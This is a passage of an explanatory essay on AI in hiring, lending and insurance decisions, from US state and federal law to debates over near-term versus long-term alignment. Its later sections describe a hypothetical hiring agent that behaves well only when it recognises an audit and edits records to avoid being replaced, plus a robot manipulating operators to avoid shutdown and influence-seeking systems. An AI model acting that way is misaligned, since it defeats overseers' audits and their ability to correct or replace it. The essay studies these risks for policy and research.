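In May 2026, Colorado replaced a broad 2024 law on AI before it took effect. The old law would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but the new one drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). From January 1, 2027, companies must instead give notices and keep records when software materially influences an important decision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the start.

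People who get an adverse decision in Colorado will be able to correct wrong personal data and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the decision. But *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the US privacy group EPIC, points out that many of the industries likely to use automated decision software are exempt. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Discrimination claims are still possible under older laws, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains that developers and deployers can each be liable in proportion to their fault. Neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination. This is a sensible answer to the dispute in the Workday case over whether the supplier or its customers are responsible.

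Illinois still imposes the duty that Colorado dropped. Since January 1, 2026, an employer there violates civil rights law if its use of AI has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, even unintentionally. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the law also bans using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups and requires employers to notify employees when using AI. The details of that notice were still in draft in June 2026. The same article reports that Connecticut has passed SB 5, a broad AI law that regulates automated hiring tools.

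California's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Starting January 1, 2027, the state's privacy rules require many businesses to give notice, answer questions about how the software reached a decision and, with exceptions, let people opt out. These privacy requirements apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. Human review exempts a decision only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. These criteria are close to the conditions under which review works, but they don't cover time or penalties.

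| Law | When it applies | Main duties of the deployer | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Solely automated decision, including a score others draw strongly on | Have a permitted reason, provide safeguards | Get an explanation, contest the decision |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk uses | Competent oversight, monitoring, logs | Ask what role the system played |
| US credit law | Any refusal of credit | Give specific reasons | Dispute errors in a credit report |
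| New York City | Software outweighs every other factor | Yearly audit, notice | Ask for another process, which the employer need not provide |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Software materially influences an important decision | Notice, records | Correct data, sometimes get human review |
| Illinois | AI used in employment decisions | Notice, no discriminatory effect | Bring a discrimination complaint |
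| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Software replaces human judgement | Notice, access to information | Opt out, with exceptions |

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Disparate impact law suits statistical systems unusually well because it applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, and a claimant does not have to prove intent. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing this law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact alone.

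The order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law in 1991, so workers can still sue, as Mobley has. But an individual seldom has the data to prove a pattern. A government agency can demand an employer's records before anyone has proved one, while Mobley waited more than two years for a court to let other older applicants join his case, and the court gave only conditional permission.

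The law is weaker in lending because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact, and lenders' duty to avoid it came largely from federal regulations. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to state in those regulations that the Act does not cover disparate impact. Without that duty, a lender has less reason to look for a model that predicts default equally well with a smaller gap between groups. States can still act under their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest.

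The federal government may also limit what states can do. In a March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considers unduly burdensome, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026). The framework is not binding and would leave states some authority over consumer protection and discrimination. A draft bill from June 2026 would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. The bill might leave in place state rules for employers and lenders that use the models, but it is unclear whether it would block duties that fall on both developer and deployer.

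### Could the rules protect worse human decisions?

Companies objected to Colorado's first law mainly because of its cost. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports fears that technology firms would avoid doing business in the state. A more serious objection is that if rules make software expensive, an employer may go back to recruiters whose decisions nobody audits, and those decisions may be worse for applicants.

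Suppose a tool makes 10 fewer mistakes per 1,000 applicants than a firm's recruiters do, and the annual audit costs $20,000. A company with 100,000 applicants a year avoids 1,000 mistakes, so the audit costs $20 for each one. A company with 500 applicants avoids 5 mistakes, at $4,000 each, and will probably give up the tool. Sharing an audit reduces the cost for each employer, but a problem at one of them may not show up in the pooled data.

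The objection has some merit, because statistical rules have usually predicted at least as well as experts, and the doctors in the heart-attack study also made large errors. But it holds only if the software is better than human judgment, which most deployers have not shown. In Wilson's study, participants treated the groups about equally until they received biased advice. An employer that wants to be excused from an audit because its tool outperforms its recruiters should have to provide evidence comparing the two.

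The rules could also treat people and software more equally. In New York, a recruiter who advances women at 70% of the rate for men doesn't have to publish anything, but a tool with the same record needs an audit. US credit law avoids this problem by requiring reasons for every refusal, whether a person or software made it. New York's Local Law 144 could similarly require impact ratios for the whole hiring process, with and without the tool, so that employers would gain nothing by claiming that a person had decided.

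## Do these problems differ in kind from long-term alignment concerns?

An audit or an appeal works only if the software does not interfere with it. That is a safe assumption about credit-scoring software, but long-term alignment concerns are partly about systems that would interfere with these checks. Researchers disagree about whether such systems would have a more serious version of the problems found in hiring, lending, insurance, healthcare and education, or a different kind of problem.

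### What "near-term" and "long-term" combine

People often call biased hiring software a near-term problem and the loss of control over advanced AI a long-term one. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these labels combine four things that can vary separately:

- Capabilities: whether the problem comes from current systems or from much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether the effects are immediate or far in the future.
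- Certainty: whether researchers understand the problem well or are speculating about it.
- Extremity: how large the effects could be.

All four are matters of degree. They are related, because anyone looking for the largest possible harms usually has to consider speculative ones, but a problem can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. Suppose schools across a country use a dropout score to steer children away from difficult courses. The software is basic and its first effects are immediate, but the children may earn less for decades and have less to give their own children. Prunkl and Whittlestone warn that researchers can neglect such cases, in which injustices from current algorithms have lasting and perhaps irreversible effects on inequality.

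Disputes about timing can also distract from the actual disagreement. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument does not depend on that happening soon. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024) that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" are both inaccurate, because bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, while failures to control AI may cause significant harm within a decade, if they have not already. They think one of the main underlying disagreements is about how likely it is that developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control. One side expects this, and the other considers it very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

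These problems would differ in kind from long-term alignment concerns only if the failures came about in different ways. A problem could become more advanced, more distant, less certain and more extreme and still be the same problem.

### Learning that changes the world

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) try to define such a difference mathematically in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*. They begin with a robot that gets a reward of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. The robot may flood the workplace to make sure the cauldron is full. A stop button may not help, because a sufficiently advanced robot could manipulate its operator into not pressing it.

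Their formal account starts with an alignment verifier, a function that takes a sequence of events in the world and returns 1 if the sequence is acceptable and 0 if it is catastrophic. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A reward is aligned if every policy that comes within ε of the highest possible reward produces an acceptable sequence with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε and δ are small numbers.

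Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think this definition is too broad. If self-driving cars worked exactly as intended, but professional drivers lost their jobs and social unrest followed, the cars' reward would be misaligned under this definition. By that standard, almost any technology is unsafe. They therefore distinguish two kinds of misalignment. It is strategic if the learner changes the world while optimising its reward, and agnostic if the learner only fits the world as it is and the harm comes later, from how people use the result.

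To make this precise, they define a buffered environment, such as a simulator, in which a system can learn without affecting the real world. They call a learner non-strategic if the policy it learns there produces acceptable sequences in that environment with probability at least 1 − δ. They attribute any harm the policy causes after release to malicious use or to the unpredictable side effects of any technology.

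They prove two results. The first is that learning from data, the method behind most statistical scores, is non-strategic. The software fits a formula to a fixed set of records, each with some inputs and an outcome. Fitting changes the predictions but not the records. The verifier checks only the records, so no choice of formula can make an acceptable set of records unacceptable. The health algorithm is an example, because its predictions could not change patients' past bills.

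The second result concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring. If it learns in a simulator, a person can check samples of what it does there. Suppose the policy goes wrong with probability greater than δ. The chance that m random samples all look acceptable is then less than (1 − δ)^m, which is at most e^(−δm). Checking log(1/ν)/δ samples is therefore enough to reduce that chance to ν. For example, if a person checks 300 samples and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that the policy fails less than 1% of the time. For a failure rate of one in a million, they would need to check about 3 million samples.

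This second proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues depends on the Human Validator Assumption, the assumption that a person who watches a sequence can tell whether it is acceptable. In their example of how it can fail, a chatbot rewarded for making people happy might discover that less intelligent people are happier, and gradually make its users less intelligent. Someone reading the conversations might not notice. The paper leaves open when the assumption holds, and concludes that reinforcement learning in the real world is not safe.

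The first result classifies the health algorithm as safe despite its racial bias, because the verifier doesn't check the decisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that agnostic failures can be catastrophic, and deny only that they are specific to AI. Their proof therefore supports a difference in how harm arises, but doesn't show which kind of harm is worse.

Their definition of "strategic" also differs from the ordinary idea of a system that plans around its overseers. An agent might behave well in a simulator because it recognises the simulator, and badly everywhere else. The definition would still count it as non-strategic, because only its behaviour in the buffered environment matters.

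However, very simple software can change the world to improve its score. Suppose an insurer's program chooses between two letters telling patients that their cover will end, and is rewarded whenever spending falls. Among patients, 12% appeal after a clear letter and 5% after a confusing one. After a few thousand letters, the program sends only the confusing one. It has reduced the appeals that could correct the insurer's mistakes, although nothing in it represents an appeal or an overseer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise stress that the problem they worry about could arise without a scientific breakthrough. A company could build a decent product from data, release it, and let it continue learning from its effects on people.

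METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, reported in August 2026 that agents had taken real-world actions nobody had authorised. Both proofs still hold, but they cover less as a result. The reassuring part of the 2020 argument was that most machine learning then in use learned from fixed data. That is still true of an ordinary credit-scoring model, but not of an agent that developers have also trained by trial and error and given tools to act with. If an agent can act outside its test environment, that environment is no longer a buffer, and checking samples from it cannot rule out harm elsewhere.

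### Lasting harm, and harm the deployer wants

Long-term concerns also seem different because nobody could repair the harm. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for a single decisive event at which humanity failed. But the health algorithm's manufacturer removed most of the measured bias by changing the outcome the algorithm was trained to predict.

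Present harms can also be permanent, at least for one person. A patient who loses three weeks of therapy may never walk unaided again, and winning an appeal a year later only returns the money. The long-term worry is that people in general could lose the ability to correct any mistakes. That would be far worse, but it doesn't mean the causes are different. A bad proxy could in principle lead to either outcome, depending on how much power the system has.

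A stronger argument for a difference is that many present complaints are about systems that allegedly do what their deployers want. If an insurer wants shorter stays, software that is better at shortening them will serve some patients worse. The usual long-term worry is about a system that pursues something nobody wants, including its developer. Bristow and colleagues make the related objection that calling a biased decision about someone's job or credit "misaligned" can be a euphemism, because it makes a harm or a trade-off sound like a technical fault.

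This argument separates intent alignment from social value alignment, but present and future systems can have either problem. The health algorithm failed hospitals that wanted to find their sickest patients, as well as the patients themselves. A very capable AI could faithfully carry out a dictator's wishes. The conflict between an operator and everyone else can therefore arise at any level of capability.

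### One problem at different levels of capability

Gabriel and Ghazavi trace the continuity back to technologies much older than AI. They cite Langdon Winner's account of how Robert Moses built a social choice into New York City's low bridges, which limited public transport from poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods to wealthier areas. Algorithms trained on the records of an unequal society can have a similar effect, and Gabriel and Ghazavi add that such algorithms can also hide the source of a disadvantage and prolong it.

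They also quote Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really desire. His point about purpose applies to the health algorithm as much as to a superintelligent machine, but the concern about interference is much less applicable because the manufacturer could change the algorithm whenever it chose.

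Gabriel and Ghazavi think AI differs from a bridge because a system that learns can behave in many more ways than a simple object can, and may find solutions or fail in ways that surprise its designers. They therefore think it makes sense to ask whether an AI agent itself is compassionate, meaning how it would act across many different situations. With a bridge, one can ask this only about the designer. A credit score is closer to a bridge in this respect than an agent that runs a whole hiring process, but there is no obvious point between them at which a new kind of problem begins.

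AI researcher Paul Christiano describes how the problem could grow in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He compares goals that are easy to measure with similar ones that are not. It is easier to persuade someone than to help them work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. Trial and error works well for the measurable goals, and machine learning makes it more powerful, so the gap between how well we can achieve the two kinds of goals widens.

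In his scenario, people cope for a while by improving the proxies and banning the worst abuses. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for anyone to understand, so even the corrections come from trial and error and serve another measurable goal. Companies increase profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. People do get richer for a time, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

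The health algorithm resembles the early part of this scenario, because outsiders could still find a better measure than cost. In the later part, people can no longer do so. The problem with sepsis software is closer to the later part, because cases are recorded only if clinicians recognised and treated them.

The second half of the essay is about systems that seek influence. Training keeps whichever policies score well. A policy that seeks influence will also score well, because doing a job properly is a good way to get more responsibility. If developers favour systems that seem trustworthy, they may only be selecting for the ability to seem trustworthy. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such policies. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, which suggests such policies could be common. But training changes a system gradually, so it may acquire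 roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to fake having it.

Christiano thinks no clean line separates a proxy that breaks down completely from a system that was never pursuing the proxy. Yet in the comments below the essay, he says he does not expect robot armies in the short term if the only problem is that people specify goals badly, because developers can train systems to produce results that people rate as acceptable. He worries about an AI killing everyone mainly if the system has learned a goal of its own. This fits the view that the problem changes in an important way when the learned goal departs from the stated one.

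Carl Shulman, another commenter, doubts that the slow decline would last. He expects that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to reverse the manipulation, and that people who could no longer do so would lose nearly all control. If he is right, the resemblance to today's proxies holds only for a brief stage and is little help in predicting the outcome.

### Can ordinary harms add up to a catastrophe?

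*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* contrasts Ord's decisive event with an accumulative path, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. People usually call these harms ethical or social risks, and none of them would threaten humanity by itself. On this view, the problems in lending or hiring could help cause a catastrophe as well as being an early illustration of one.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how this might happen without any AI trying to seize power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people in order to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true. In the United States, around 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer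 spending is about 70% of the economy. Most people can buy coffee because somebody needs their work and pays them for it.

If AI does the work more cheaply, both forms of influence weaken, because strikes become less effective and households have less to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't. The richer companies then use their money to influence laws and public opinion, so a loss of influence in one area causes losses in others. In a milder version, people remain comfortable but no longer decide where the economy is going, while in a worse one they cannot afford land, energy or food.

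The invented call centre now needs people to answer its phones, so it loses money if its software rejects good applicants and has some reason to correct the software. Once AI answers the phones, the centre no longer needs applicants and loses that reason. Applicants then lose the protection that the centre's financial incentive gave them, which was never a legal one, even though nothing has malfunctioned.

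Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions would not be enough to keep people in control. In their account, people lose control through a long series of harms that deployers want, which weakens the argument that such harms are separate from long-term alignment concerns.

The main weakness of the accumulative argument is the step from many separate harms to a permanent one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both papers, points out that such accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. But a country whose institutions are failing might also struggle to build data centres, and a visible disaster might lead governments to stop AI development.

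The five fields provide evidence for some of the steps, such as proxies that drift from their purpose and deployers who profit from errors, but no evidence that the harms are approaching a threshold. Some practices have also been reversed. England abandoned its exam algorithm within days, and Earnest agreed to stop using the default rates of applicants' universities. But people won those reversals while they still had votes, courts and bargaining power, which Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

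### Does a common aim make it one problem?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, use a definition of the field to argue that these problems are continuous with long-term alignment concerns. They count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. By this definition, work on biased hiring software belongs to the same field as work on agents that might escape control.

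They reject narrower definitions partly because these would separate harms with a common cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in the text it learned from. They also describe many feared catastrophes as scaled-up versions of familiar social harms. For example, researchers already study how AI distorts democratic debate, and permanent political disempowerment would be an extreme case of that.

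The definition reasonably marks out a field, but it doesn't settle whether the problems in that field are of the same kind. Doctors treat both broken legs and infections because both harm patients, yet only an infection can become resistant to treatment. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that harms from autonomous AI agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

The definition may also leave out part of what is wrong with present systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place many questions about power and legitimacy outside AI safety because these are not naturally questions about reducing harm. For example, a patient may object that an insurer set a rule without asking anyone, even if the rule does her no harm.

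### Four systems compared

The table compares cases to show more clearly where the difference lies. Three of the systems are real: the health algorithm with its cost proxy, the nH Predict tool as the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth describe it, and an LLM that screens résumés.

The fourth is hypothetical. Suppose the call centre hands all its hiring to an AI agent and rewards it for good retention figures. During training, good figures always brought the agent more access and a bigger budget, and it has come to pursue both for their own sake. It chooses the best applicants when it recognises a test, but at other times it favours people likely to praise it and edits any records that might lead the centre to replace it.

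| | Cost proxy | nH Predict, as alleged | LLM screener | Deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which goal is wrong? | The stated one | The stated one, once a forecast becomes a limit | The learned one | The learned one |
| Whose intention does it violate? | Patients' and, in part, the hospital's | Patients' | Applicants' and the employer's | Everyone's |
| Does it resist correction? | No | The software does not, but the company may | No, although instructions may not fully work | Yes |
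| Is the failure visible? | Only with data on health | In single cases, but the pattern is hard to see | Only in careful tests | The agent conceals it |
| Can people undo it? | For future patients | Payments can be restored, but lost care often cannot | For future applicants | Only if they notice while they still have control |

An LLM screener can learn a wrong goal, as the deceptive agent does. Several models in the study by Xu and colleagues strongly preferred their own writing, though nobody had asked them to. "Goal" is a loose term for this preference, since the screener does nothing to bring about more of what it prefers. But the employer's request was reasonable, even if it left things unspecified as contracts do, and the fault lay in what the model had learned. A better instruction only partly fixes the screener, unlike the health algorithm, which a better label would have fixed.

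The insurer's tool is the least like the deceptive agent in whether it does what its operator intends. If the allegations are true, the operator got what it wanted, so making the tool follow its operator more faithfully would not help the patients, although it would fix the agent's problem. The health algorithm and the LLM screener are more like the agent, because all three fail to do what the organisations using them want.

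The deceptive agent differs from all three existing systems only in its resistance to correction, because it would look for a way around any remedy. A fault can persist without such resistance. GPT-4o's preference for its own writing largely persisted when it was instructed to ignore the source, but the model was not trying to preserve that preference.

Companies can resist correction even when their software doesn't. A firm may keep its data private, contest every allegation and continue to use a profitable system for years, so a patient may find the firm as hard to correct as an AI system that resists correction. But outsiders can influence a firm. A court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, and former naviHealth staff talked to journalists. An AI agent that controls its own records has no colleagues who might leak them, and a court order is of little use if the agent's operator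 doesn't know what to look for.

Problems are hard to see in all four systems. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, note that unfair decisions are often hard to detect because developers choose algorithms for how well they perform the task, and undesired effects go unnoticed. With an ordinary score, the remedy is more checking. If a tool wrongly rejects 1% of applicants and an auditor correctly checks 300 random decisions, the chance of finding no errors is about 5%.

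If the agent also wrongly rejects 1% of applicants, but recognises 95% of the audited cases as tests and handles those properly, errors appear in only 0.05% of the audited cases. The chance that 300 checks find nothing then rises to 86%, and the auditor would need about 6,000 checks to get the same assurance. If the agent recognises every test, more checks of this sort don't help at all, so the difference becomes one of kind rather than degree.

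Existing models already have part of this ability. Those that Vohra and Ravikiran tested could usually recognise an undisguised name-swap audit. The study did not show that the models changed their answers as a result, but an auditor can no longer assume that an LLM screener, like a simple credit score, cannot tell an audit from ordinary use.

People's ability to undo a failure depends on the system's power as well as its goals. If the deceptive agent controls hiring at one call centre, the owner can shut it down and go back to recruiters, though the centre will have made some bad hires and some people will have lost careers. Shutting down similar agents may stop thousands of firms from working if those agents control their hiring, payroll and security. Firms could become just as dependent on software with no hidden goals, once the staff who knew how to do the work have left.

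## Does work on one set of problems help with the other?

Different kinds of problems can share some remedies. For example, a court's power to demand a company's records could help with both a biased hiring tool and a deceptive AI agent, even if a name-swap audit helps only with the hiring tool.

### Alignment as a technical aim

In a 2022 post, Paul Christiano defined alignment (specifically, intent alignment) as the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designer wants. His main reason for working on it is the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction, which he put at around 10–20%. He considers current systems useful for testing alignment techniques because they cannot take over the world but often do things their designers did not want.

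Christiano worried that companies were using alignment techniques to make their products cautious and inoffensive, and that people frustrated by those products might turn against alignment research itself. He therefore separated the technique from the choices it makes possible. If alignment works, one developer can let its model discuss politics, another can forbid it, and legislators can restrict both. As an alignment researcher, he wanted to influence only the decision whether to deploy a system with a significant risk of killing everyone, which he thought nobody should do.

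By this definition, an LLM screener's tendency to rate its own writing higher is an alignment fault, but an insurer's decision to stop paying once a patient reaches the average length of stay is not.

One reader objected that alignment techniques could give a few large developers unprecedented power. Christiano expected competition to limit that power, and thought people who dislike a use of AI should oppose that use directly. Others thought the title, "AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications", implied that alignment is separate from present-day problems, when the post separates it only from companies' decisions about their products.

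### Casper's reply

AI researcher Stephen Casper agreed about the backlash but argued against treating work on existential safety as separate from work on near-term applications. He counted any hard problem involving AI and society as a near-term application, including biased decisions about people, and gave three reasons for working on such problems.

First, harms short of a catastrophe matter in themselves, just as health and poverty do. Second, solving them would produce technical tools and laws that people could adapt for more dangerous systems. For example, making recommendation software work well would require better ways to distinguish what people want from what they only seem to want. Third, the work would win allies. Casper thought that people concerned about present harms often felt dismissed by those concerned about extinction, and that this feeling caused more hostility to alignment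 than inoffensive chatbots did.

The first reason is the strongest because it doesn't depend on lessons carrying over to advanced AI. A patient who gets the right care benefits either way. The third has the least evidence. Casper calls the point overwhelmingly clear but cites only his own conversations. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the engineers building AI are the people to win over, and that many of them see campaigners against bias as annoying scolds. Neither offered data on how many allies either approach would gain or lose.

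### What could carry over

Methods for learning preferences are a promising example of work that could help with both sets of problems. The survey on donor hearts and the training of LLMs on people's ratings raise the same questions about how to handle inconsistent answers and whose answers should count. But the heart survey worked because respondents could understand the outcomes they were comparing, and people may not be able to understand a very capable system's plans.

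AI ethics and AI safety research already overlap on this subject more than on most others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field. They used an LLM to score how far each paper engaged with the other field, and checked part of the LLM's work themselves. About 95% did not engage substantively, and only 59 joined the two fields' problems in a single approach. Around 31% of those 59 dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the unengaged papers. None dealt with making systems robust against attack, compared with 20% of the unengaged papers. This could mean that robustness techniques have little to offer the other field, or that hardly anyone has tried them there.

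Parts of an audit could also carry over to more capable systems. An auditor of such a system would need at least as much access as outside researchers had in the best studies of health and hiring software, and the legal right to demand it.

Institutions may be the most useful thing to carry over, because they take years to build and rarely work well at first. In New York City, complaints about hiring software failed to reach the right people, and it is better to discover that problem there than with a system that could do irreversible damage. Casper adds that laws and bureaucracy around present systems could later make it harder to deploy risky ones. They could also delay a better sepsis model, so this is a benefit only where the delay does more good than harm.

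### Techniques that stop working

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, accept that solving present safety problems could help with later ones, and that fairness and accountability could become matters of survival if AI gains global influence. But they warn that techniques that work on present systems but fail on stronger ones "could yield a false sense of security".

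A technique like this can be worse than none if people keep trusting it after it becomes less effective. Suppose one system in ten has a serious fault, and a test catches 90% of faulty systems and never fails a sound one. Out of 1,000 systems, 910 pass and 10 of those are faulty, so a pass lowers the risk from 10% to 1.1%. Now suppose the test catches only 10% of faulty systems in a stronger generation. Then 990 pass and 90 of those are faulty, so the risk is still 9.1%. A company willing to accept a 2% risk would not have released an untested system, but it will release one that passes if it still trusts the old 1.1% figure.

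Hiring audits have already shown signs of this problem. LLMs can often recognise an undisguised name-swap test. The gaps between groups also reversed direction between an early model and later ones, so a correction designed for one model could widen the gaps in another.

Critch and Krueger treat which techniques will still work as a research problem in its own right. One way to study it is to plant a known fault in each new generation of systems and check whether the test finds it, much as Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to their data. This would show whether the test was getting worse at finding faults of that type, but it would be less informative about faults nobody had thought to plant.

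### Learning from real failures

Research on future systems can also benefit from studying what has gone wrong with existing ones. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three problems from a well-known list of technical safety problems with real cases.

In two fatal crashes, the ability to override a car's automated driving system had little value because the driver wasn't ready to use it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her crossing the road, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could also review how its drivers behaved but rarely did, and US accident investigators blamed an inadequate safety culture. In a Tesla crash two years earlier, the driver relied on the system too much to react in time.

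In another case, a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years on IBM's Watson cancer adviser. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so the software learned from guidelines and journal articles. When a new drug changed lung cancer treatment on the basis of 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, Watson could not adjust to so few cases. When the programme ended, no doctor had trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

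Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety research should pay more attention to engineering mistakes, check its theories against real cases, and consider everyone a system affects as well as its designer's intentions. The advice fits the evidence from insurance and hiring, where supervisors' targets and reviewers' time mattered as much as the software.

However, people can learn from an accident only if they survive it and notice it. Nobody could learn from a failure that permanently removed human control. Near misses are therefore especially valuable. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons from earlier technological disasters, recommends that organisations examine their own conduct after each near miss.

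Incident reports also need enough detail to show where a failure began. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 AI incidents involving children and argues for classifying failures by how they happened, for example through misuse, leaked private data or poor oversight, so that the remedy can address the cause. Even detailed reports miss harms such as the health algorithm's racial bias, which no single patient could have noticed.

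### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Even if the two kinds of work help each other, they may compete for money and attention. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the "Distraction Argument" that a focus on unlikely but extreme risks takes talent, funding and attention from harms that already fall mainly on marginalised people. In their analysis of 6,442 papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one research community. This separation doesn't show that either community takes resources from the other.

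*Big bang, low bar* makes the reverse complaint, that critics use present harms to dismiss a risk they have not properly assessed. It responds to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday because AI already poses risks. The complaint is partly fair, since evidence that hiring software is biased does not make a later catastrophe less likely, but the possibility of a catastrophe is no reason to neglect that bias either.

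The distraction claim also involves several steps, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each one. In one version, talk of extinction makes AI seem more powerful and so attracts investment. But ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk did attract money, someone would still have to show that the money reduced efforts against present harms.

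*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024, that tested the claim on individuals. The 10,800 participants were all in the United States except for 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how large their impact would be.

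The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
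| Likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses. The fall of 0.42, the only result that favours the distraction claim, narrowly missed the usual threshold, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points around the +0.11, so the true change could be a fall of about 0.2 at most. People in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw.

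This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people care much less about bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post from the long-term side, takes it as proof that the distraction claim is false. That goes too far, because people can rate two risks highly without choosing between them, but a foundation cannot spend the same dollar twice and a parliament has limited time for legislation. The experiments also measured reactions to a single set of headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

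There is less evidence about institutions, and it points both ways. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, covered bias, privacy and job losses even though warnings of extinction had been in the news for months. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, compared with the $570,000 over five years it gave in 2021. But at the UK's AI summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks concerned catastrophes or related subjects. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that this change narrowed its work to national security and dropped civil society's concerns. None of these examples shows what would have happened without the talk of catastrophe.

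People worried about extinction from AI may have their own reason to discuss its present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that public concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for advocacy and communications organisations, so other researchers should repeat the test.

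### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that the two groups cooperate without settling their dispute. They borrow the legal idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Such an agreement suits cases where the disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent.

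They argue from history that experts have more influence when they are united. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. They also think that nanotechnology researchers, who argued publicly in the early 2000s, missed a chance to shape policy. These are a few selected cases, so they illustrate the argument more than they test it.

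Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can break down when circumstances change, and can end a debate that might have produced a better policy. A vague agreement is worse, because everyone can support "responsible AI" without doing anything. They therefore want agreements on specific measures, preferably ones that do not depend on how fast AI advances.

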